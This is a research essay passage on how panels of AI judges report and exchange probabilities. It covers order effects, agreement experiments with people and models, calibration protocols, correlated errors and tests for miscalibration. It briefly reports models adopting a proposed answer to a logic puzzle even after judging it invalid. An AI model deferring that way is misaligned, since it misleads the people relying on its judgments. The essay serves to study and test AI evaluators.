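A judge that knows the results of two tests should report the same probability whichever result it read first, unless the order is informative. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models often violate this but argue that the resulting error can be small. After two versions of Qwen2.5 had seen 256 random symbols, their predictions for the next symbol were typically within a few percentage points of the exact Bayesian answer. Almost any sensible method would do well with that much data, but even after only a few symbols, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequencies.

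Chlon and colleagues also prove that averaging a model's predictions over different orders never increases its expected error, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. If a judge reports 0.9 when the passed test comes first and 0.5 when it comes last, the examiner can use the average, 0.7, though averaging does not remove an error that occurs in every order.

The effects are larger in a more realistic task. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), changing the order of medical evidence changed 29 to 53% of the final outcomes, partly because some models gave a diagnosis before seeing everything. When a model had seen the same evidence in both orders, its stated probabilities were similar. Even then, the two orders led to different diagnoses in 6 to 21% of cases, excluding one model that usually stopped early. Comparing only the final diagnoses would therefore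 overstate how much the stated probabilities differed.

### When a report can stand for a posterior

Treating a model's reported probability as a posterior is most reasonable when a recent reasoning model has the prior and the reliability of the evidence in its prompt, and can run code if the calculation is hard. It is least reasonable for small models and for token probabilities read without any reasoning. Most of the models in these experiments were small or at least a year old by December 2026, so the strongest current models may do better than those tested.

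Ordinary judging lies in between. The judge reasons, but it must itself estimate the prior and the strength of the evidence, and it gets each item in a new conversation. An examiner can reduce the known errors by using the same wording for every judge, asking for written probabilities, fixing the evidence in advance, and averaging over several runs and presentation orders.

The examiner should then measure the remaining error by rewording the questions and by asking each judge about the same items in negated form. Suppose these changes move a judge's average report by 0.06. Wording could then account for the whole of a 0.05 gap between two judges' averages, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.30, and in that case the examiner can go on to check the base rate, the choice of questions and the priors. The examiner can also use this measurement to set the width of the ranges in the linear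 program, which would otherwise allow only for rounding.

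## Experiments in which people or models tell each other their probabilities

The experiments described so far questioned each model alone, but Aumann's theorem is about agents who have heard one another's probabilities. In theory, Bayesian agents with a common prior reach agreement if they keep announcing their probabilities. Experiments with people and with language models show how far real exchanges depart from that result.

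### People who start from the same prior

In *Public and Private Information*, McKelvey and Page (1990) gave members of a group private evidence, asked for their probabilities, showed everyone a summary of the reports, and let them revise over several rounds. Perfect Bayesians would have pooled all their evidence this way. The participants roughly followed the theory but pooled only part of their evidence.

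In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) tested whether people keep disagreeing after they have enough information to agree. They picked one of four urns at random, and 48 students in groups of six, who knew what each urn contained, bet on whether the chosen urn belonged to Group 1 or Group 2.

| Urn | First compartment | Second compartment | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 green, 1 red | 3 white, 1 black | 1 |
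| B | 1 green, 3 red | 1 white, 3 black | 1 |
| C | 3 green, 1 red | 1 white, 3 black | 2 |
| D | 1 green, 3 red | 3 white, 1 black | 2 |

Each student privately saw one ball from the first compartment. A green ball favors urns A and C, which are in different groups, so everyone should still have given each group a probability of 0.5. The students then watched 14 public draws. In half of the games, all 14 came from the second compartment. If most of these balls were white, the urn was almost certainly A or D, so a student who had seen green should have given Group 1 a probability of about 0.75, and one who had seen red about 0.25. Their probabilities should therefore diverge after the same public evidence, even though they share a prior and interpret the draws in the same way.

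After each draw, the students could place up to nine bets on each group. They earned 10 points for each winning bet and gave up n points for the nth bet on a group, so a student who gave a group a probability of 0.35 did best to place three bets on it. After the last draw, the students saw how many bets all six had placed on each group so far, and bet once more. If all of them had been rational and had known this about each other, they would now have agreed.

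The students still disagreed in 9 of the 24 games. In 16 of the 144 final decisions, a student went against the majority of the earlier bets, although that majority had picked the right group in 21 games. The groups made two such decisions in their first games, five in their second and nine in their third, so practice did not help.

Andreoni and Mylovanov estimated that students gave their own earlier bets 2.6 times as much weight as other students' bets, when the two should have counted equally. Much of this difference came from the roughly 20% of students who had favored one group after the first ball, when they had no reason to. They gave their own bets more than ten times as much weight as other students' bets. Among students who had bet correctly on the first ball, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

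In the other half of the games, the public draws came from both compartments, and disagreement became less common as the draws accumulated. The students accepted evidence they saw directly but discounted it when they had to infer it from other people's bets. Andreoni and Mylovanov attribute this to excessive doubt about other people's reasoning. Some doubt was reasonable, because a fifth of the students did bet without evidence, but the students who trusted others least were mostly the ones making that mistake.

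This does not contradict Aumann's theorem. The experimenters fixed the students' prior about the urns, but the theorem requires a common prior about everything relevant, including how the other participants choose their bets. Suppose judge A reports 0.9, judge B reports 0.1, and their evidence is equally good and independent. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other's number is random, each treats the other's evidence as 70% reliable instead of 90%. A then moves only to 0.79 and B to 0.21. They agree about how often patches are correct and how reliable the checks are, but not about how likely each judge is to report a random number.

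In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026), participants learned another person's initial probability for a factual statement and the accuracy of a new piece of evidence. They expected the other person to revise less than people actually did. This could slow agreement, because in the announcement process a speaker who doesn't change their probability reveals that their evidence is strong, and a listener who attributes this to stubbornness learns less about that evidence.

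### Calibration in place of a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proves an agreement theorem that requires neither a common prior nor Bayesian updating. For each question in a long series, two parties take turns stating a probability until their numbers are within ε of each other. They then learn the answer before moving on to the next question.

Each party has to be *conversation-calibrated*. Take all the questions on which, in a given round, one party replied v after the other had just said v′. The statement must be true on a share v of them, or

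Σ (v − y) = 0,

where the sum covers those questions and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The condition uses only the last two messages, whereas a Bayesian would take the whole conversation into account. Bayesians with a correct prior meet it automatically.

If both parties are conversation-calibrated, then over a long enough series they agree to within ε on all but a share δ of the questions, after at most

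1/(ε²δ)

rounds. To see why, suppose A says 0.9 and B replies 0.5 on some group of questions. If B is conversation-calibrated, half of these statements are true. The average squared error is then 0.41 for A's report and 0.25 for B's. The difference, 0.16, is the square of the gap between the two numbers. In general, a reply that differs from the previous message by more than ε lowers the average squared error by more than ε². As long as the parties still disagree on at least a share δ of all questions, each round lowers the overall average by at least ε²δ. That average can't start above 1 or fall below 0, which limits the number of rounds.

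The conversation therefore also makes the predictions more accurate. The limit on rounds is high, at 1,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1. Collina and colleagues also give a method for making any model conversation-calibrated, but it learns from the answers, and the number of questions it may need grows like 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion in this example. With n parties, the limit on rounds becomes 2n/(ε²δ), provided that one party is calibrated towards each of the others and they are calibrated towards it.

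Disagreement beyond the limit therefore proves that at least one judge is not conversation-calibrated, whatever their priors. The same condition also gives a more practical check than running 1,000 rounds, since it needs only one reply per question and no answer key. If A is calibrated, 90% of the statements to which it assigns 0.9 are true. If B's replies are calibrated given A's message, their average on those statements must equal the share that are true, which is also 0.9.

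For the judges with separate, independent checks, B's documentation check is expected to pass on 41 of 50 answers to which A gives 0.9, and fail on 9. If B pools the evidence correctly, it replies 0.988 on the 41 and 0.5 on the 9, which average 0.9. If B ignores A and repeats its own 0.9 or 0.1, its replies average 0.76. B would then fail the check on its replies, even though the judges' separate reports would pass the no-trade test.

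Parties can agree without having pooled what they know, as the earlier example of two coin flips showed. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which the final predictions are about as accurate as the best rule in a chosen set that uses both parties' data. Whenever some rule in that set beats a constant guess, some rule from the sets chosen for each party's own data must also beat it, if only slightly. The result also requires each party's predictions to hold up against its own set of rules after every message. The condition holds for linear rules of limited size, but it fails for the two coins, because neither flip alone helps to predict whether they match.

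*Collaborative Prediction* also shows that one exchange of first opinions may not be enough. In one example, each party's best prediction and the best combined prediction are all linear, yet no formula applied to the two separate predictions is as accurate as the best combined prediction. An examiner also shouldn't stop a conversation as soon as the numbers match, because agents can fall in and out of agreement, as *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) points out. That paper calls agreement *lasting* only if no further message could change what either agent reports.

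### Models that exchange answers or probabilities

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested these ideas on neural networks, starting with an artificial task they call chained parity. In a version with three fair coin flips, Alice sees flips 1 and 3 and Bob sees flip 2. Write each flip b as +1 or −1. The probability that the statement is true is

0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

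Suppose the flips are +1, −1 and +1. Alice knows b₁ but can't see b₂, so the other terms average to zero and she says 0.70. Bob infers b₁ from her number, adds his own flip and says 0.55. Alice infers b₂ from his number and says 0.45, which is the correct probability given all three flips.

If Alice and Bob may only say "true" or "false", Alice says "true", and Bob, at 0.55, also says "true". He would have said "true" at 0.85 as well, so Alice learns nothing about his flip and repeats her answer. Their final answer differs from the best one in a quarter of all cases. Shi and colleagues prove that with more flips, exchanging yes-or-no answers still conveys only the first flip, while exchanging probabilities conveys one more each round. When they trained small neural networks on the task, the networks that exchanged probabilities followed the theoretical curve, while those that exchanged answers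 stopped improving. Two judges that tell each other only "pass" or "fail" can therefore agree immediately and leave most of their evidence unused.

The probabilities must also mean what they appear to mean. Shi and colleagues describe two common distortions by the formula

reported number = 0.5 + c·(p − 0.5) + λ·(m − 0.5),

where p is the speaker's correct posterior and m is the number the previous speaker gave. A speaker with c above 1 is overconfident, and one with c below 1 is too cautious. A positive λ means that the speaker leans towards the previous number. Since p already takes the previous message into account, the last term counts it twice.

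Suppose Alice says 0.70 and Bob's posterior is then 0.55. With c = 0.5 and λ = 1, he reports 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.2 = 0.725. Alice knows that an undistorted report would be either 0.55 or 0.85. If she picks the nearer value, she concludes that his posterior is 0.85 and gets his flip wrong, because he has moved his report closer to hers.

Anyone who knows c, λ and both messages can solve the formula for p, unless c is 0, because then Bob's evidence has no effect on his number. Shi and colleagues prove that a correction program can learn to recover p without knowing c or λ, given enough examples with known answers. In general, the program needs to see the previous message as well as the report, because a report of 0.725 corresponds to a different p after 0.70 than after 0.30.

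They then turned to mazes on a 6-by-6 grid, where each of two agents sees a different half of the cells. Small networks trained on the task solved more mazes with each of four rounds if they exchanged probabilities, but not if they exchanged only moves. In one case, the first agent gave a probability of 0.49 to moving right and 0.39 to moving down, the correct move. The second gave 0.89 to moving down, and the first then raised its own figure to 0.99. When Shi and colleagues distorted the messages using their formula, performance collapsed over the rounds. A correction based on the current and previous messages restored nearly all of it.

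The results were weaker for four OpenAI models that had no special training on mazes: GPT-5, the older GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. Pairs of agents attempted each of 30 mazes 10 times. They discussed every step for four rounds, and one wrong move ended the attempt. Exchanging written probabilities was no better than exchanging moves for three of the models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. Correcting the written probabilities before exchanging them at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds, and it improved their calibration for all four models.

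Part of this gain comes from the route's overall direction. It runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any report favoring up or left with equal chances of down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the trained correction, which suggests that the correction mainly supplied this base rate. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds.

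Shi and colleagues also measured probabilities by asking a model ten times and counting how often it chose each move. For GPT-4.1-mini, these sampled probabilities worked better than written ones and about as well as the correction. For GPT-5.4-nano, they were no better than written ones, because they were badly overconfident except when all ten answers matched. So an examiner can't assume that repeated sampling reveals what a model actually believes.

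Passing on an agent's full response, including any written reasoning, brought the success rate close to zero for both models tested. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map, so it could read mazes well enough. The prompts told the models to hurry and limited their reasoning, which may have made long messages especially hard to use. Shi and colleagues measured success and calibration, but not how often the agents still disagreed after the last round. Their results show that evidence is easily lost between models, but not whether the models had a common prior.

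### Distrust, poor updating and deference

An examiner who lets two judges talk can therefore misread both disagreement and agreement. Lasting disagreement can come from distrust, as it did among Andreoni and Mylovanov's students, or from the errors in updating that experiments on single models have found. Judges can also agree through *deference*, where one adopts the other's number without weighing it against its own evidence. Deference is a serious possibility for language models, since Kawada and Kellis found that models almost always adopted a proposed answer to a logic puzzle even after correctly judging it invalid.

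The table below uses the earlier example of judges with separate checks. It shows how B would reply to hearing A say 0.9, under several kinds of behavior. In the last column, the examiner has told B that A's number is random, so B should ignore it.

| Judge B | Reply if its check failed | Reply if its check passed | Average reply to 0.9 | Reply to a random 0.9 if its check failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
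| Pools the evidence | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Thinks A's number is random half of the time | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Pools the evidence but has a prior of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Ignores A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Averages the two numbers | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Copies A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Distrust and a different prior produce almost the same replies here, so the examiner could not tell from the conversation alone which of them caused the disagreement. The examiner can tell from B's report before it hears from A, because with a prior of 0.2, B gives 0.03 after a failed check instead of 0.10. The examiner can also show B the result of A's tests instead of A's number. B then moves to 0.50 if its only problem was distrust of A, but stays at 0.20 if its prior is 0.2.

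A judge that copies passes the check on average replies as easily as one that pools the evidence. The examiner can detect copying by keeping A's message the same and changing B's own evidence. If B replies 0.90 whether its own check passed or failed, its reply doesn't reflect that evidence, which corresponds to c = 0 in the distortion formula. The random number measures copying directly, since any movement towards it is a mistake.

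Averaging is harder to notice because it gives the right answer when one judge reports 0.9 and the other 0.1. But if two independent checks both pass and each judge reports 0.90, the probability should rise to 0.99, while a judge that averages stays at 0.90. The examiner should therefore include questions on which the first reports match, and should know whether the judges' evidence is separate, because 0.90 would be correct if both had run the same tests.

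Changing who speaks first is another easy control. If the judges have made separate checks, correct pooling ends at the same number in either order. Suppose instead that A holds 0.9, B holds 0.1, and the second speaker always copies the first. They then end at 0.9 when A speaks first and at 0.1 when B does. If both copy at the same moment, they swap numbers.

When the examiner can't control the evidence, they need the true answers to some questions to tell pooling from copying. In this example, each judge's separate reports have an average squared error of 0.09. Pooling lowers the error to about 0.055. Copying leaves it at 0.09, even though it makes the judges agree on every question.

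## What has been observed in panels of AI judges

Running judges separately stops them from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Individual judges were wrong on 28 to 36% of the pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them.

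### The effective number of judges

Kohli measures what such a panel is worth with a formula from survey sampling. Record a judge's error on an item as 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average error of n judges has variance

σ²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

For m independent judges the variance would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

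m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and this m is the *effective number of judges*. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to judges that choose the better of two answers. Its main panel was five small open-weight models with two prompts each. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the color is silver".

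| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product descriptions | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

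Choosing judges from different companies hardly reduces the correlation between them. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the panel's average correlation to 0.46. Ambiguous items explain only part of the correlation, because the effective number was still below 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

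More accurate judges can share more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of the items, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found, across hundreds of models, that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall.

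The effective number describes how much the panel's average error varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Their mixed panel of eleven had the highest effective number, but its majority was right on 91.5% of the items, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. In another experiment, they kept the judges' votes fixed and reversed the reference answers on selected items, so that the majority was nearly always wrong there. Reversing 20% of the answers made the majority less reliable but made the panel look more independent, as the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

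### When agreement indicates correctness

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If equally accurate judges had made independent errors, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Unanimous labels were more reliable in the product study. An expert checked 100 labels on which all 21 of Scarinci and colleagues' judges agreed and overturned none. The expert overturned 12 of 300 labels that had a less than unanimous majority. All 400 labels also matched the one assigned by the program that generated the examples, so the judges' agreement was not the only evidence for them. Zero errors in 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The two panels had similar effective numbers but very different accuracy when unanimous, so an examiner can't infer one from the other. The product task was probably easier, because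 seeing whether a description says "silver finish" takes less judgment than deciding whether one sentence implies another.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) mostly examined how often a model agrees with itself. Students on a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from versions of GPT-4.1, using difficult four-option science questions and competition mathematics. When at least 80% of a model's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for the full GPT-4.1 and 36% of the time for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement predicted correctness in every comparison, but only weakly.

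Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions.

| Claude model | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The last column adjusts for models choosing some letters more often than others. Two models from different companies seem prone to the same wrong answers, but the numbers are small, the result for Opus could be due to chance, and a few of the official answers may be wrong.

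Some of the agreement comes from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although that figure is imprecise because there were only 48 questions. An examiner can reduce this kind of shared error by giving each judge the options in a different order.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four judges read records of an AI agent's work and named the step at which it went wrong. All four named the same step in only 8 of 70 cases. The researchers concluded that the panel amounted to two families with different biases, one that blamed early steps and one that blamed late steps or declined to answer. Some of the disagreement was random, since when judges were asked the same question three times, they gave the same answer each time in as few as 5 of 20 cases.

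These judges gave no probabilities, but their disagreement limits how confident they could reasonably have been. In each of the 62 cases where the judges disagreed, at least one of the four answers was wrong. At least 62 of the 280 answers were therefore wrong, and at most about 78% were right. If the judges had stated a probability that each answer was right, and those probabilities had averaged more than about 0.78, at least one judge would have been overconfident.

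### How shared errors hide miscalibration

The no-trade test flags judges that disagree too often or whose average reports differ. Shared errors cause neither, so judges with identical reports always pass, whatever errors they share.

We can calculate how much a partial overlap hides. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong on a share e of them, and their errors have correlation ρ. They are both wrong on a share e² + ρe(1 − e). They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens on a share

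2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ).

Suppose each judge reports 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half, as in the worked case, but is wrong on 30% of all the questions instead of the 10% its reports imply. If the judges share a prior, they can disagree on at most 20% of the questions.

| Error correlation | Disagreement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42% | Fail |
| 0.21 | 33% | Fail |
| 0.39 | 26% | Fail |
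| 0.56 | 18% | Pass |

The correlations in the table are zero and three of the average correlations measured above. The judges are equally overconfident in every row, but the test no longer detects their overconfidence when the correlation is that of the three frontier judges.

Those frontier judges were wrong on about 8% of the items, so a typical pair would disagree on about 6.5%. If they reported 0.99 for every verdict, they would fail the test, because calibrated judges reporting 0.99 could disagree on at most 2%. If they reported 0.95, they would pass, although only 92% of their verdicts were right. From the disagreements alone, one could prove only that the judges' average error rate was at least 3.2%, which is 40% of the actual rate. If their errors had been independent, this lower bound would have been 92% of the actual rate.

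Calibrated judges with the same evidence make the same errors, so a high error correlation does not by itself mean their probabilities are bad. It is a problem when someone counts their reports as separate pieces of evidence.

An examiner needs true answers to measure the overlap. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items, and Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 trusted labels to choose a voting rule. The labels must include items on which the judges agree.

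### The alarm for judges that give verdicts

Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm, described earlier, is the closest existing method, and it works on verdicts like those in these studies. He summarizes the 25 MT-Bench comparisons with these counts for the two graders, GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors.

| | Second grader: a better | Second grader: b better | Second grader: tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First grader: a better | 3 | 2 | 0 |
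| First grader: b better | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| First grader: tie | 1 | 6 | 3 |

(His two papers disagree about which of the graders was GPT-4.)

An answer key can divide 25 pairs among the three verdicts in 351 ways. For each division, the alarm calculates how many of each grader's verdicts could be right. Under one key, both graders are at least two thirds accurate on every verdict.

Two thirds is the exact limit, so the alarm should go off for any requirement above it and for none below it. Suppose that, for each verdict in the key, both graders must be right on more than two thirds of the pairs with that verdict. The second grader called only 3 pairs ties, so the key can contain at most 4 ties. It chose a only 4 times, so the key can contain at most 5 pairs in which a is better. The first grader chose b 10 times, so the key can contain at most 14 pairs in which b is better. These add up to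 23, which is too few for 25 pairs.

Corrada-Emmanuel also gives the verdicts that most human experts chose, which make it possible to check what the alarm would have missed.

| Experts' verdict | Pairs | First grader right | Second grader right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a better | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| b better | 14 | 9 | 12 |
| Tie | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Judged by the experts' verdicts, the first grader was right on only 25% of the pairs in which a was better, and the second on only 14% of the ties. An alarm set at 50% should still have stayed silent. The graders made 21 errors between them, and their 9 disagreements prove only that they made at least 9. (Corrada-Emmanuel's item-by-item list implies 11 disagreements, so one of his tables probably contains a mistake.)

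This version of the alarm uses only how often each judge gave each verdict, much like comparing two judges' average reports. Two judges with the same totals would pass even if they disagreed on every pair. Corrada-Emmanuel describes a stricter version that could catch such judges by using the joint counts of their verdicts. In the yes-or-no example from *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, only one pair of judges, Mistral-Large and GPT4-Turbo, set off the alarm for every possible number of correct answers.

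| | Alarm for verdicts | No-trade test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Verdicts on the same items | Probabilities for the same statements |
| Main assumption | Every item has one correct verdict | Each report is the judge's actual probability |
| Required accuracy | Chosen by the examiner | Implied by each judge's own reports |
| Small samples | Exact for the items tested | Must allow for sampling error |
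| Meaning of a failure | At least one judge is below the required accuracy | At least one judge is miscalibrated on these questions |
| Blind spot | Shared wrong verdicts | Shared errors in the probabilities |

The alarm never goes off by chance, because it concerns only the judges' accuracy on the items they evaluated. But a judge that gives only a verdict cannot indicate uncertainty.

### Existing data on several models' probabilities

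The no-trade test needs probabilities from several models for the same statements, and forecasting studies already contain them. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 forecasting questions. Each round for outside entrants has 500 questions (forecastingresearch, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*), and the project's code page links to public datasets that the project updates every night (forecastingresearch, *ForecastBench*).

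Studies of AI judge panels usually report how accurate the models are or how similar their errors are. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a feasibility check, but it tests whether each of 15 models is consistent with itself and does not look for bets between models. An outsider betting against GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts could guarantee an average profit of about 0.2% of the money staked. Two other studies publish enough figures to carry out part of the no-trade test.

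In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave "yes" too high a probability on average.

| Model | Average report minus actual share of "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o | 0.118 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.140 |

The models answered the same questions, so their average reports should match if they share a prior, but Gemini's average is 0.069 higher than Claude's. The standard error of the difference, calculated from Spiro's figures, is about 0.012, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Rounding could explain the difference only if it shifted the two models' reports in opposite directions by an average of more than 0.03 each.

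The models therefore fail the test, but they could still share a prior. In the earlier example of a wrong base rate, the judge with weaker evidence stayed closer to that rate. The same may have happened here, since Claude was the most accurate of the three and had the smallest excess. The test also does not detect the part of the excess that all three models share.

Spiro also reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. This number can't be compared with the correlations for verdicts. Two calibrated forecasters that give every coin toss a probability of 0.5 have an error correlation of 1, because neither can predict the coin. The same caution applies to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), where the correlation between six models' squared errors rose from 0.42 for events before the models' training data ended to 0.62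 for later events. The researchers suggest that the models fall back on similar base rates when they know little, which may be reasonable.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected probabilities from 15 models for 254 statements from the prediction site Manifold. On the main set of 208, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.273 to 0.413. A calibrated judge that reports p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Every model scored worse than 0.25, most by too much to be due to chance. The published scores also allow a comparison that doesn't use the true answers.

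The *spread* of several forecasts on a question is their average squared distance from their own average. The average squared error of the forecasts equals the squared error of their average plus this spread. The 15 Brier scores average 0.342, and Douven gives a Brier score of 0.266 for the average forecast, so the spread is about 0.076. We calculated the spread from the scores, but it depends only on the forecasts.

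A common prior limits the spread. Let m be the share of statements that are true, and let y be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If a judge's reports x are calibrated, the average of x is m and the average of xy equals the average of x². Expanding the square then gives

average of (x − (m + y)/2)² = m(1 − m)/4.

This holds for every judge. On each question, the forecasts' mean squared distance from their own average is no greater than from any other number, including (m + y)/2. The spread is therefore at most m(1 − m)/4, which never exceeds 1/16 (0.0625), however many judges there are.

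The observed spread of 0.076 is above this limit. Its standard error is at most 0.008, because the spread on a single question is at most 0.25, so the excess is at least 1.7 standard errors and probably more. The 15 models' reports therefore probably have no common prior. But each model answered each question only once, with its usual randomness, and random variation alone can push the spread above the limit even when judges share a prior. Douven's data could be used to look more closely at two or three models at a time, ideally after averaging repeated answers.
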